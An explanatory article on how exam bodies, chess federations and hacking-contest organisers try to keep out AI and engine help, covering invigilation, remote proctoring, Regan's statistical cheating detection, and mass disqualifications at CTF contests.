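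Organisers also try to stop accomplices outside the hall from following the game live. The World Cup and the World Amateur Championship delayed their broadcasts by 15 minutes. In a game where each player has two hours for 40 moves, a pair of moves takes up to six minutes on average, so an accomplice relying on the broadcast would be running an engine on a position at least two or three moves old. The delay doesn't stop an accomplice in the room, so spectators in Goa had to hand in their phones and watches after the first viewing session. Anyone who left during a session couldn't return until the next one.

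### Controlling the computer

Searches are enough when people work with a pen or a chessboard, but programmers and many exam candidates need a computer. For on-screen exams, JCQ (2026) bans the same personal devices as for written papers and lets candidates bring only the equipment that the exam allows.

The safest arrangement is for organisers to supply the computers, install only the software the task requires and connect them to a network that reaches only the exam or contest server. A list of permitted addresses works better than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can name every site that offers a language model. A network restriction does not stop contestants from using a phone with its own mobile connection, so organisers still have to keep phones out. Nor does it stop them from running a model stored on their own laptop. Researchers who block AI services on laptops in laboratory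 trials face the same two problems.

AI companies can also restrict access to their tools. Fortune (2025) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours for China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, in June 2025. Users who asked why were told it was to keep the exam fair. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* reports that Chinese platforms planned to block question-solving again in 2026. Such blocks can stop a candidate who has got a phone past the invigilators from using these tools, but they cover only the companies that take part, and they inconvenience other people who want to use the same features. They suit an exam that a whole country sits at the same time, and would be much harder to arrange for a test with sessions all over the world.

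In 2026, LakeCTF, a capture-the-flag contest at the Swiss university EPFL, held its final in person and banned AI completely. Ten teams totaling 80 people spent eight hours on about 20 challenges. According to EPFL (2026), co-founder Luca Di Bartolomeo said it was the first major open capture-the-flag contest with a full ban, though regional ones had tried it. He was surprised by how much the players liked the rule. One player said that in recent months the contests had mostly come down to who had the better AI.

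Those reactions come from the organisers and a few finalists, in an article by EPFL, the host university, so they are better evidence that a ban can be popular than that everyone obeyed it. The article doesn't describe how the organisers enforced the ban. With the teams in one room, the organisers could at least watch people's screens, which nobody can do in an online qualifying round. A few challenges also left little for a language model to do, such as retrieving a plastic duck from a paddling pool with a piece of string.

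### Watching candidates at home

Remote invigilation is meant to recreate the exam room in a candidate's home. The candidate shows the room to a webcam, and a person or a program watches the video for other people or for signs that the candidate keeps looking away from the screen. Screen capture gives the invigilator a copy of the candidate's display. A locked browser shows the exam full-screen and stops the candidate from opening other programs, copying the questions or visiting other pages.

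In a remote exam, the camera shows only part of the room, and neither screen capture nor a locked browser has any effect on a second device. The larger problem is that the candidate owns the computer, chose the room and had time to prepare both. Unlike an invigilator in an exam hall, a remote invigilator has to trust the candidate's equipment, because they see everything through it.

FIDE supervises online games with a camera, a shared screen and sometimes a microphone, and it can penalise a player who turns them off. But it doesn't presume that a player cheated because the camera was off or the connection dropped. This is fair, since honest players have bad connections too, though an arbiter can lose sight of a player for several minutes without learning whether they cheated.

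Many exam bodies adopted remote invigilation during the Covid-19 pandemic, and two large ones ended most of it in 2026. The accountancy body ACCA has more than 500,000 students worldwide, according to The Accountant. Since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in centres, except in countries where it has no centres. ACCA stopped selling most remote sittings of its on-demand exams in November 2025, though students could still use those they had paid for, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Only its diploma in sustainability remains available remotely in every country.

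The FAQs attribute the decision to concerns about security "as technology evolves" and don't mention AI. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that cheating systems were advancing faster than the safeguards against them. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that she said technology, led by AI tools, had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

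The LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, moved back to test centres in August 2026. Since August 2023, candidates had been able to choose between a centre and their home. In February, Susan Krinsky, who runs operations at the Law School Admission Council, attributed the change to test security in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* and did not mention AI. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to services that had helped people cheat on the remote test in mainland China. The decision is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular, but better evidence that remote invigilation had failed to keep out determined outsiders. Candidates who can get help from a paid helper during a remote test can also get it from a language model.

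Krinsky also says that remote candidates were only about 40% of the total but accounted for most score holds, in which the council delays a result to protect test integrity. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely to have a score held as someone in a centre. This fits with experts' much higher estimates of cheating in online chess, but a hold is only a suspicion. Remote sessions may also give reviewers more reasons for suspicion, such as a face drifting out of view. Candidates also chose where to sit the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

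Scores from before and after the change could be more informative. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, some ACCA students said they would watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. A fall would suggest that some people had been cheating at home, but it could also happen because candidates were tired from travelling a long way. The LSAT may allow a cleaner comparison because its content and format stayed the same, according to LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026). However, LSAC introduced new test software in the same month. To isolate the effect of supervision, an exam body would have to randomly assign candidates to sit the exam at a centre or at home.

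### What the malpractice figures count

In summer 2025, exam boards in England penalised 4,735 students for malpractice in GCSEs and A levels, the exams pupils usually take at 16 and 18. That was 0.3% of those who received results, according to *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) by Ofqual, the exams regulator. Of the 5,025 cases, 2,225 involved phones or other communication devices, and 100 involved plagiarism using AI, up from 85 the year before.

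Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) explains that the figures include only cases that someone reported and an exam board penalised, so 0.3% is not the share of students who cheated. It leaves out students who cheated without anyone noticing and may include students who forgot to take a phone out of their pocket.

The number of cases also depends on the rules and on how thoroughly schools check. Pupils could wear ordinary watches in exams until these were banned in September 2021. Wearing one can now be recorded as malpractice, and Ofqual counts watches among "other unauthorised materials", which made up 14.6% of cases in 2025. A school that started checking pockets with a metal detector would probably record more phone offences even as fewer pupils managed to use a phone.

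Exam boards also imposed the most serious kind of penalty, which includes disqualification from a paper or a whole qualification, in 24.2% of cases involving phones in 2025, up from 13.6% in 2022. Ofqual's figures don't establish whether the offences had become worse or the exam boards stricter.

The AI figure is probably the least complete. Ofqual counts AI misuse as a form of plagiarism, which typically occurs in coursework, so a candidate who used a chatbot on a phone during an exam might be recorded only as a phone case. The figure of 100 cases among nearly 1.4 million students, or about one in 14,000, is also implausibly low as an estimate of how many misused AI in their coursework. It more plausibly counts the cases that teachers noticed and could prove.

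AI cases are more common in vocational courses, where students do much of their work as assignments. FE Week (2026) reports that AI accounted for 320 of 420 plagiarism cases in the vocational and technical qualifications that count towards school league tables. We would expect this if exam halls keep most AI out and assignments don't. But assessors of written assignments also have more reason to look for AI, so differences in behaviour can't explain the whole gap.

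### What supervision costs

In-person supervision is often hardest on people who live far from a centre. ACCA students told PQ Magazine that Northern Ireland had one centre, that Devon and Cornwall had none, and that one of them faced a 280-mile round trip. The LSAT allows remote testing for people who live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a centre, according to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. Someone who lives 170 miles away and can get there in under three hours doesn't qualify and must make a 340-mile round trip.

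Disabled candidates may find an unfamiliar test centre harder to work in than their own room, or may be unable to reach one. ACCA offers them extra support inside its centres. The LSAT lets people test at home, with a live human invigilator watching, if they have an approved medical need that no centre can meet. In *No Room for Flexibility* (Kilian, 2026), Shea Holman Kilian accepts that cheating is a real concern but worries about applicants who already face many obstacles on the way to law school. Exceptions are the best answer, though each one preserves some of the weakness the exam body wanted to remove. A small number of remote candidates is at least easier to watch closely than 40% of all test-takers.

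Searches also need staff. FIDE recommends one fair play specialist for every 50 players at its top events. Scans at the World Amateur Championship usually took no more than 30 seconds, but at 30 seconds each, one officer would need 25 minutes before every round to scan 50 players.

Supervision also covers only the time people spend in the room. Chess players legally prepare their openings with engines at home, and a student can memorise an essay that a model wrote the week before. Someone who does well in a supervised exam has shown what they can do without AI that day, but may have learned much of it from AI.

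The most serious limit on supervision is time. A long chess game or LakeCTF's final fits into a day, but even two days of exams may require someone to watch a pupil overnight. Nobody can supervise a novelist for a year, or a film crew through months of shooting and editing. A scientist writing a grant proposal needs colleagues, data and the internet, so a sealed room would keep out much of what makes the proposal good. An award body could test whether a novelist can write by having her write a chapter under supervision, but it still wouldn't know who wrote the book she entered.

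## How chess infers engine help from a player's moves

When a search finds nothing, or nobody was searched, investigators can still examine the moves. Players in serious tournaments write down every move, so anyone can later check the games with an engine. Kenneth Regan does this for FIDE, and in 2022 TIME reported that his method was the only one the federation had approved. He quickly screens everyone in a tournament, then runs a slower, full test on the few players who seem to need it.

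### Screening a tournament

The screening software counts how often a player chose the engine's first choice and measures how much worse the player's other moves were, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). It combines the two results into a Raw Outlier Index on the scale of Regan's coin-toss example, with 50 as normal for the player's rating and a standard deviation of 5. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, calls 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red, which are three, four and five standard deviations above expectation. He prefers at least 100 positions, which usually takes about four games.

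Arbiters can have the screening results within an hour of the last game. In an event as large as the Chess Olympiad, they should expect one or two honest players to score 65, according to Regan in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*. In a small event, a 65 is a reason to watch the player and the spectators more closely. The screening also helps arbiters deal with complaints. A player who checks an opponent's game at home may count a match if the move was the engine's top choice at any moment, although that choice often changes early in a search, or may pick out the ten moves that looked most suspicious. The screening avoids both biases because it runs the engine for a fixed time and by default counts every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

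The screening index can't support a verdict, because it compares a player with the average for his rating without adjusting for the positions he faced. Four games full of obvious recaptures will produce a high index. Regan reports that he most often finds this cause when he follows up with a full test, and that a player who screened above 65 often turns out to be completely normal.

### A probability for every move

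The full test takes hours of computing per game. An engine first evaluates every reasonable legal move in each position. The model then estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each one. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) describes the model's core, which uses no knowledge of chess beyond the engine's evaluations and the move played.

One method of inferring engine help measures how much worse each move is than the best one, then scales the difference. In more than 150,000 games, players made larger errors the further the position was from equal, so the method gives the same loss less weight in a lopsided position. From an equal position, a move x pawns worse than the best one gets a scaled loss of d = ln(1 + x), so a one-pawn loss becomes 0.69 and a three-pawn loss becomes 1.39. The scaling also narrows the gap between a two-pawn blunder and a five-pawn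 blunder, which may be equally likely to lose the game.

The model next turns each scaled loss into a weight between 0 and 1:

y = exp(−(d/s)^c)

The best move has a weight of 1. If q is the probability of the best move, then the probability of any other move is

p = q^(1/y)

and the software finds the q that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

The parameters s and c describe the player. Regan calls s "sensitivity", meaning how well a player notices small differences in value, and a lower s is better. This is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test. The parameter c is "consistency", and a higher c means fewer bad mistakes. Regan and Haworth estimated both from games between players within about 10 points of the same rating. Their estimates were s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for players rated 1600.

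Suppose an equal position has only three legal moves: the best one, one that is a tenth of a pawn worse, and one that is half a pawn worse. With those parameters, the formulas give probabilities of 67%, 31% and 2% for the 2700 player, and 59%, 31% and 10% for the 1600 player. The 2700 player finds the best move only slightly more often, but the 1600 player is about five times as likely to choose the worst one. Counting matches with the engine therefore misses some of the evidence, and Regan also measures the size of the errors.

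The 2011 model fitted its data well for top players and slightly less well for weaker ones. It projected that players rated 2700 would match the engine on 56.2% of moves, and they matched on 56.3%. For players rated 1600, it projected 44.0% and the actual figure was 42.9%. Regan has since added a third parameter, h, related to how deeply a player thinks. According to *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, he trained the later version on in-person games from 2010 to 2019, at 25-point rating intervals from 1025 to 2825. He puts the relative error of its probabilities at about 4% for most ratings, which would be accurate enough for a bookmaker taking bets on chess moves with a 5% margin.

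### From probabilities to a z-score

Regan explains the next step with a 1,000-sided die. A move with a probability of 31% gets 310 sides, and one roll at each position simulates how an honest player of that strength might have played. Repeated rolls give the range of honest results that he needs to calculate a z-score.

He calculates it for three statistics. The first is the match rate, the share of moves that were the engine's first choice. The second is the average scaled error per move. The third is a match rate that also counts moves the engine valued equally with its first choice. *Four Data Science Curveballs* reports that such ties occur in 8–10% of positions. If they weren't counted, a player's score would depend partly on the order in which the engine lists tied moves.

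For the match rate, add up the probabilities r that the player would find the engine's first choice in each position. This gives the expected number of matches. If M is the actual number, then

z = (M − Σr) / √(Σr(1 − r))

With a projected match rate of 55% over 250 positions, a player is expected to match the engine's move 137.5 times. If the probability is the same in every position, the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7.9. A player with 165 matches is 27.5 above expectation, for a z-score of about 3.5. An honest player would do that well about once in 4,300 attempts.

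That calculation assumes that every position is equally hard and that a player's moves are independent. Easy positions add very little variation because nearly everyone gets them right. If 50 of the 250 positions had a probability of 95% and the other 200 had 45%, the expected number would still be 137.5, but the standard deviation would fall to 7.2 and the z-score would rise to 3.8. Moves also aren't independent, since one plan can determine several of them. Regan corrects for this by cutting z-scores by 10–15%, which would bring 3.8 down to between 3.2 and 3.4.

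The more serious omission is uncertainty about the player's strength. The tables in Regan (2013), *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, show the match rate rising by 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points. If the player in the example were 100 points stronger than assumed, his z-score would drop from 3.5 to 3.0.

Regan tests whether his method's z-scores follow a bell curve by running millions of trials on "Frankenstein players", which he creates by resampling real games in sets of 4, 9 or 16. There is some evidence that scores from cruder versions of the test don't follow one. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an economic consultancy's review of the method, cites a 2015 study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro of 120,000 games played before 2005, when cheating with an engine was close to impossible. At least 92 players would still have looked suspicious. Under a bell curve, the 240,000 individual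 performances in those games should produce about one false alarm at the threshold of 4.5 that Oxera describes. Either extreme honest games are much more common than the bell curve implies, or the study's version of the test was less careful than Regan's, who wants at least four games before he draws a conclusion. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because his software isn't public, and TIME noted in 2022 that his method had not gone through formal peer review.

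### Forced moves and Hans Niemann

A recapture is the simplest kind of forced move. In a position with one good move and two alternatives that each lose three pawns, the 2011 formulas give a 2700 player a 95% chance of finding the good move and a 1600 player an 82% chance. Matching the engine's move there barely helps distinguish a strong player from a weak one, or a human from an engine.

The expected match rate varies with the positions a player faces. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, but Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. Regan's model projected 56.8% for Tal and only 51.0% for Karpov, whose positions offered more choice. Someone who compared only the raw rates would have thought that Tal was far more accurate or had engine help, which did not become practical until 20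 years later.

In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew and later accused Niemann of having cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann matched the engine on 71% of his moves, about ten points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually does. But Regan told The Spectrum, his university's student newspaper, that the model had projected 69% (*From 'toilet-gate' to anal beads*). He appears to have been describing the game against Carlsen. If that game supplied 40 positions for the test, the two-point difference is less than one move. Regan judged that Niemann had played well, about one standard deviation above expectation, and that his best moves had mostly been easy to find.

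Regan also examined two years of Niemann's games, online and in person. ChessBase (2022), a chess news site, reported that he found no reason whatsoever to suspect cheating. TIME reported more carefully that he had found normal play but had not exonerated anyone. The website Pawnalyze had analysed the points Niemann scored and found that he had risen faster than anyone of his calibre. Both findings can be true, because points depend on both players. At the Capablanca Memorial, which Niemann won, he made about as many errors as the model projected, while his opponents played worse than usual. A player's own moves are therefore usually better evidence of engine use than the points scored.

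Regan's test could not address the popular theory that somebody had leaked Carlsen's opening preparation. Carlsen's tenth move had never appeared in a database, yet Niemann said he had happened to study it before the game. A player who memorised an engine's replies at home would match the engine at the board, whether he prepared the line honestly or because of a leak.

In October 2022 Chess.com, the largest chess website, published a report alleging that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Regan largely endorsed the report, which cited him in support of some of its findings, although many people thought it contradicted him. It dated the suspicious games to August 2020 and earlier, and Regan's two years began at about that point. Niemann had admitted to cheating online at 12 and 16. The report found no conclusive evidence that he had cheated in person.

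Chess.com also had evidence that no arbiter in a hall collects, because it records how long each move takes and whether the player switches to another window. In 2022 it employed about 20 people to review games. If the moves give a z-score of 3.5 and the behaviour gives another 3.5, and the two are independent, Regan combines them as (3.5 + 3.5)/√2, or 4.95, which is very strong evidence even though each score alone would leave room for doubt. Independence is hard to satisfy, though, because a player who thinks of a good move quickly may produce an odd move and an odd time for the same innocent reason.

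Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August without a court ruling on whether the statistics were right. Chess.com restored Niemann's account and stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in the St. Louis game and agreed to play Niemann again.

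### Three cases with other evidence

The case of the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller is valuable because an accomplice said which games he had helped with. Feller won a gold medal for his board at the 2010 Olympiad. In 2012 the accomplice, Cyril Marzolo, confessed to supplying most of Feller's moves in four of the nine games, though Feller denied cheating.

On the 71 moves that Regan tested from those four games, the model projected a match rate of 60.1%, and Feller's was 71.8%. That is a z-score of only 2.18, which an honest player would reach about once in 70 attempts. His average error was stronger evidence, with a z-score of 3.37. Regan tested against the engine Rybka, but he mentions a rumour that Marzolo used another, Firebird. This would explain the gap between the two z-scores, since two strong engines may disagree about the best move while both avoid mistakes. Regan also converts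 the errors into a rating, which for those moves was 3240, far above any human's. In the other five games it was 2547, and Feller matched the engine less often than projected.

So a player who took an engine's advice on most moves of four games barely stood out on the simplest statistic. Regan knew which four games to test only because Marzolo had named them in his confession. Otherwise, Regan would have had to include the five games that looked ordinary or choose the suspicious ones after seeing the results.

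The evidence against Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian, was weaker. Players accused him after the Zadar Open in 2012 and again at Kyustendil in 2013, and Regan's analysis supported them. Ivanov denied cheating, and nobody found a device. Late in 2013 he refused to take off his shoes for a search at another Bulgarian tournament, and the organisers disqualified him. His refusal is evidence independent of his moves, but it is hard to say how much it adds, because an innocent player might also refuse after a year of accusations.

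The case of Igors Rausis, a Latvian-Czech grandmaster, left the least doubt. At Strasbourg in 2019, officials found a phone in a toilet he had used. TIME reports that he confessed when confronted with Regan's data, and FIDE banned him for six years. The phone and the confession are good confirmation of the statistics, though the confession isn't wholly independent of them because they partly prompted it.

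These cases can't establish how sensitive the test is. They became famous because somebody noticed something suspicious, often an implausible run of results, which also produces a high z-score. Cheats who played only slightly better than usual are much less likely to be among them.

### Why chess suits this method

Chess engines can serve as a reference because they play better than the people being tested. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) gives this as one reason for using chess to study how people make decisions, along with the large number of recorded decisions and the wide range of skill among players. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, a set of slides on Regan's model, suggests that the engine needs to be only 200 to 400 rating points stronger than the player. Regan and Haworth estimated that the engine they used in 2011 played at 2650 to 2700 in the mode they used, which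 was too weak by that standard for testing elite players, but today's engines are strong enough.

Regan can use ratings to check his baseline for honest play against thousands of players of the same strength. He also scores each decision separately, so nine games give him more than 250 small tests instead of just nine results.

Training a neural network on known cheats' games has worked less well. Oxera describes a 2021 study by Patria and colleagues that used 5,000 online games. Its networks classified 52–57% of new games correctly, when guessing would get about half right. The researchers had to assume that every move by a banned player came from an engine, which must often have been false. Regan accepts a less sensitive model because he can explain how it reached a result, which matters when a player disputes the result.

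### Help on a few moves

A strong player may need an engine only once or twice in a game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) ran games between weakened engines. One well-timed move from a strong engine raised White's average score from 0.51 to about 0.71, and two raised it to about 0.82. A score of 0.82 corresponds to a rating advantage of about 260 points.

Suppose a cheat takes engine help on two hard moves per game, and would have found 40% of those moves himself. Over nine games, about 11 more of his moves will match the engine's choice. With 30 positions per game and a projected match rate of 55%, his z-score would be about 1.3, which is ordinary. If he did the same in every game for 100 games, it would reach 4.4. This is consistent with Regan's claim to TIME that he will eventually find any pattern of cheating, however occasional. But a cheat who uses an engine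 only in the last round of each tournament adds many honest games to the sample, and catching him could take most of his career.

*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) reported a similar result with simulated cheats, who took help after the hardest positions and played honestly otherwise. Over a match of 40 games of 40 moves each, the paper's detector had essentially no chance of catching a cheat who took help on five or fewer moves per game. It caught 15% of those who took help on eight moves per game, 79% at 12 and all of them at 20.

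Turk and Polson's detector uses the timing of a player's good moves. An honest player tends to make more mistakes as positions get harder, while someone who consults an engine in difficult moments may improve just when others would slip. Regan's match count is the same whether a player finds three hard moves and misses three easy ones or does the reverse. Turk and Polson rearranged the moves of simulated honest games so that the best ones came at the hardest moments. This left the match rate, average error and z-score unchanged, so a test based on them could do no better than chance. Given one honest and one rearranged game, their detector identified the rearranged one about 75% of the time.

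That proves a blind spot exists, but it isn't much evidence about real cheats. To stay undetected, a player would have to make deliberate mistakes in easy positions to balance the help he received in hard ones, and those mistakes could lose him the game. The simulation also built in the pattern the detector measures, which is better moves just after the position becomes difficult. Match rate and error easily caught someone who took a little help on every move, but Turk and Polson's timing measure did only slightly better than chance. They sensibly recommend combining timing with match rate and error, and say the next step is a trial on real games with known cheating.

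If officials recalculate a z-score after every round, an honest player gets many chances to cross the threshold by luck. Turk and Polson address this by multiplying the evidence from game to game, so that ordinary games shrink the total and surprising ones increase it. If the model of a player's honest play is right, the chance of ever wrongly flagging that player stays below a limit set in advance, however long officials watch. In their simulation, with the limit set at 1%, none of 400 honest players was flagged.

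The same problem is worse when an accuser searches a long record for something improbable. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, himself the target of a bad match-rate argument in 2006, publicly suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 out of 46 in online blitz games was too unlikely to have been achieved honestly. Nakamura is one of the world's best players and has played a huge number of such games, usually against much weaker opponents, so we should expect some long streaks. Chess.com generated nearly 2,000 reports on his games and found no cheating. In July 2026 FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about other players, including David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky.

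### Players who are better than their ratings

A child who has improved by 300 points since his last rated tournament will look a little like a cheat, because his expected match rate is about 4.5 percentage points higher than his rating suggests. This adds about 1.4 to his z-score over 250 positions and about 2.9 over 1,000. More data usually protects honest players from bad luck, but it raises this child's z-score because the model underestimates him in every game.

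The Covid-19 pandemic made this a large practical problem. Official ratings did not change for long periods while children practised online, and many returned to in-person play far stronger than their ratings indicated. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* describes estimating their true strength as Regan's main scientific work since the pandemic. He used a simple formula for how fast young players improve, which he later revised for preteens. In October 2022 he also reduced its projections for players who had passed 2000. He complains that nobody had good studies of how young players' ratings normally develop, a gap exposed by the argument over Niemann's rise from 2465 to 2700.

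Raising a junior's expected strength makes a false accusation less likely, but it also makes real cheating harder to detect. In the earlier example, the z-score of a player with 165 matches in 250 positions falls from 3.5 to 2.1 if the investigator allows for 300 points of improvement. The best remedy is probably to estimate the junior's strength from other recent, closely supervised games, where those exist.

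### Go and poker

Go also has programs far stronger than any human, and its games contain even more moves than chess games. But a position may offer hundreds of legal moves, many of nearly equal value, and no one has published a baseline for Go as thoroughly tested as Regan's. In 2018 the organisers of an online European team league found the Italian player Carlo Metta guilty of using the program Leela, largely because 98% of his moves in part of one game were among Leela's top three choices. An appeals panel overturned the decision. The 98% figure means little without an estimate of how often an honest player of his strength would pick one of the top three in those positions.

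The standard of honest play can also change. Keren cites a large analysis of professional Go that found human decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals study with these programs and copy their ideas, so a model trained on pre-2016 games would make many honest players look suspicious today.

Computer help is even harder to infer in poker. Programs called solvers calculate nearly unbeatable strategies, but a good poker strategy has to be unpredictable. With a certain hand, a solver's strategy may be to bet 60% of the time and check 40%, with the same expected value for both choices. Neither choice is then an error, and a bet doesn't show whether the player used a solver. Short-run results are also a poor guide to a player's skill because they depend mostly on luck, and poker has no universal rating like the one in chess.

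An investigator can still compare how often a player makes each choice with how often the solver recommends it. Suppose honest players bet 50% of the time in a given situation and the solver recommends betting 60% of the time. To reach a z-score of 3.5, the same as the chess player's over 250 positions, the investigator would need to see the situation about 300 times. If it comes up once in 200 hands, that takes about 60,000 hands. Combining many situations would require fewer hands, but the investigator would have to know how honest players of similar skill behave in each one.

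## Programming and hacking contests: detection and separate divisions

Organisers of online contests usually have less to examine than a chess investigator, who has the complete game. In a capture-the-flag contest, they may see only the flag a team submits and the time it arrives. Programming sites also receive the contestant's code. Organisers can still look at how fast people solve problems and in what order, how many wrong answers they submit, and how they did in earlier contests. All of these signals have become weaker now that models can solve most of the problems in a typical contest, not only the easier ones.

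### Timing, guesses and code

The challenges lead for RITSEC's 2026 capture-the-flag contest, who writes as sylvie.fyi (2026), designed several of its 36 challenges to separate people from models by speed. A competent player would probably need 20 to 30 minutes for one of these, and a model almost no time. In one challenge, a web page's styling code imitated a computer processor. Players had to notice this, extract the program it was running and work out what input the program would accept. None of these steps was very hard, but many teams seemed to finish them all within 10 minutes, which even a very good player was unlikely to do.

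Submission times are hard to interpret if teams can save up their flags. A team might spend two hours on five challenges and then submit all five flags within a minute. RITSEC therefore required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it. If a team follows this rule, its submission times show when it solved each challenge. A team that submits suspiciously fast also can't defend itself by saying it had saved up the flags.

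In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax (2026) argues that banning teams for quick solves doesn't stop a cheat from getting a flag in two minutes and waiting 25 before submitting it, and that organisers can't easily tell a model from a human genius. Waiting puts a team at a disadvantage when speed decides the ranking, so timing may still catch cheats who are trying to win, but it is much less likely to catch those who only want a respectable place.

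The order in which a team solves challenges can also help detect AI use. People tend to start with easy challenges or with the kind they know best. *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 2026), by an experienced player, describes programs that start a separate copy of Claude on every challenge at once, so the flags arrive in whatever order the copies finish. Hack The Box (2026), a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, includes "progression patterns" among the evidence it may review before awarding prizes. But its contest allows teams of up to 30 people, who could also work on every category at once. The order is also less useful as evidence if a model solves nearly everything in the first hour.

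Bursts of wrong answers were the best evidence of AI use at RITSEC. A model that can't solve a challenge will often invent a flag in the right format. For a challenge called "Rusty Anchor", it might produce a flag that spells "rusty anchors sink ships" with some of the letters replaced by numbers. This looks plausible to someone who pastes it in without reading the model's reasoning, but a person working on the challenge would have no reason to try it. Most disqualifications were for invented flags, and the organisers questioned those teams only if they appealed. This method mainly catches careless users, though, since a player can check the model's answer before submitting it and a better model may check its own.

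Programming sites can compare contestants' code with similarity software, which typically ignores variable names and spacing and looks for shared structure. It can catch someone who copies a friend's program and renames everything, and it may also catch two strangers who gave the same problem to the same model. But a model can write the same program in many ways, and a contestant worried about a match can ask for another version. Honest contestants can also submit similar code. An easy problem may have only one natural solution, and AtCoder allows libraries that an AI wrote before the contest, so two people could submit the same long passage without cheating.

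A contestant who finishes in the middle of the table for two years and then wins deserves a closer look. Comparing contestants with their own past results only works if those results were unaided. Someone who has used a model in every contest already has a high rating and never shows a jump, and a new account has no history. Ranks are also relative, so if half the field starts using AI at the same time, those contestants may rise only a little while the honest ones fall behind.

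### When the whole field speeds up

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a large student hacking contest that is also open to others. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared six years of its records. The table shows the results for hard challenges among teams ranked 6 to 50, and the point gap between first and fiftieth place.

| Year | Hard challenges solved, ranks 6–50 | Gap between 1st and 50th |
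|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

The 2022 gap isn't directly comparable because that year's contest had more challenges. In 2026, the top 50 teams all completed every challenge, and only their finishing times separated them. One team finished the ten-day contest in under eight hours. The security company OtterSec argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that once AI brings everyone close to the maximum score, the remaining differences mostly come from luck or how much computing a team can buy.

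The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. This measures only the fastest of nearly 3,000 teams, so a few teams with good agents (models that can carry out a long task by themselves) could have caused the whole drop. The results of ordinary participants are better evidence that AI use was widespread. Across all teams, the solve rate for hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. Half of the US middle and high school teams solved at least one hard challenge, compared with about a fifth the year before.

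Kearns and colleagues infer AI assistance by ruling out three other explanations; they did not observe which tools anyone used. They judge that the challenges were about as hard as before. Leaked solutions usually produce a late spike among weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened. They argue that if the contest had simply attracted more talented people, everyone's performance should have risen, but only 41% of returning participants improved their percentile after 2023, compared with 84% before AI tools were widely available.

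That last argument is weak. A percentile depends on how everyone else performs, so an influx of talented newcomers would push returning participants down, which is what happened. The 84% also comes entirely from people who competed in both 2021 and 2022, when picoCTF had expanded its track for beginners. More beginners would have made it easier for returning participants to move up. AI is still the most likely cause, because it is hard to see what else could have more than doubled the share of school teams solving a hard challenge within a year. But we can't tell from these records how many participants used it, or which ones.

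Nobody outside the university has confirmed the analysis from the underlying records. Results from other contests do show that agents were capable of such performance. Kearns and colleagues cite a Hack The Box event in April 2025 at which five of eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges, and the best of them finished just outside the top 20 in a field with 403 human teams. The most direct evidence from picoCTF itself came from participants who complained that their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. Some of these participants were contesting a disqualification.

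### Mass disqualifications at RITSEC and BYUCTF

RITSEC disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams for breaking its AI rule. The organisers mostly checked the leaders, so this count isn't an estimate of how many teams cheated. They reviewed the top 15 to 20 teams every few hours during the contest, then about the top 50 and the leading academic teams afterwards. Of the 50 highest-ranked teams in the world at the time, 36 took part, and RITSEC disqualified 28 of them.

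Organisers also asked teams they suspected how they had solved particular challenges, and a poor explanation could lead to disqualification if an AI had blatantly written it. They disqualified nobody for speed alone. About 20 teams appealed, and one succeeded. That team, WombatWarfare, is fourth of 663 in the final table published by CTFtime (2026), a site that ranks hacking teams, so a wrong decision could have deprived a team of one of the top places. One successful appeal in about 20 doesn't give the false positive rate, because most disqualified teams never appealed and the same organisers decided both the disqualifications and the appeals.

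The main account of these events is on sylvie.fyi, written by someone who helped make the decisions. Players who commented on CTFtime (2026) agree that RITSEC banned many teams, and one put the number at more than 100. Some praised the organisers for making the effort, while others complained of vague rules and "vibe banning". Three accounts posted the same complaint word for word, so the comments don't reliably show how many players objected. They also don't establish that the banned teams had used AI.

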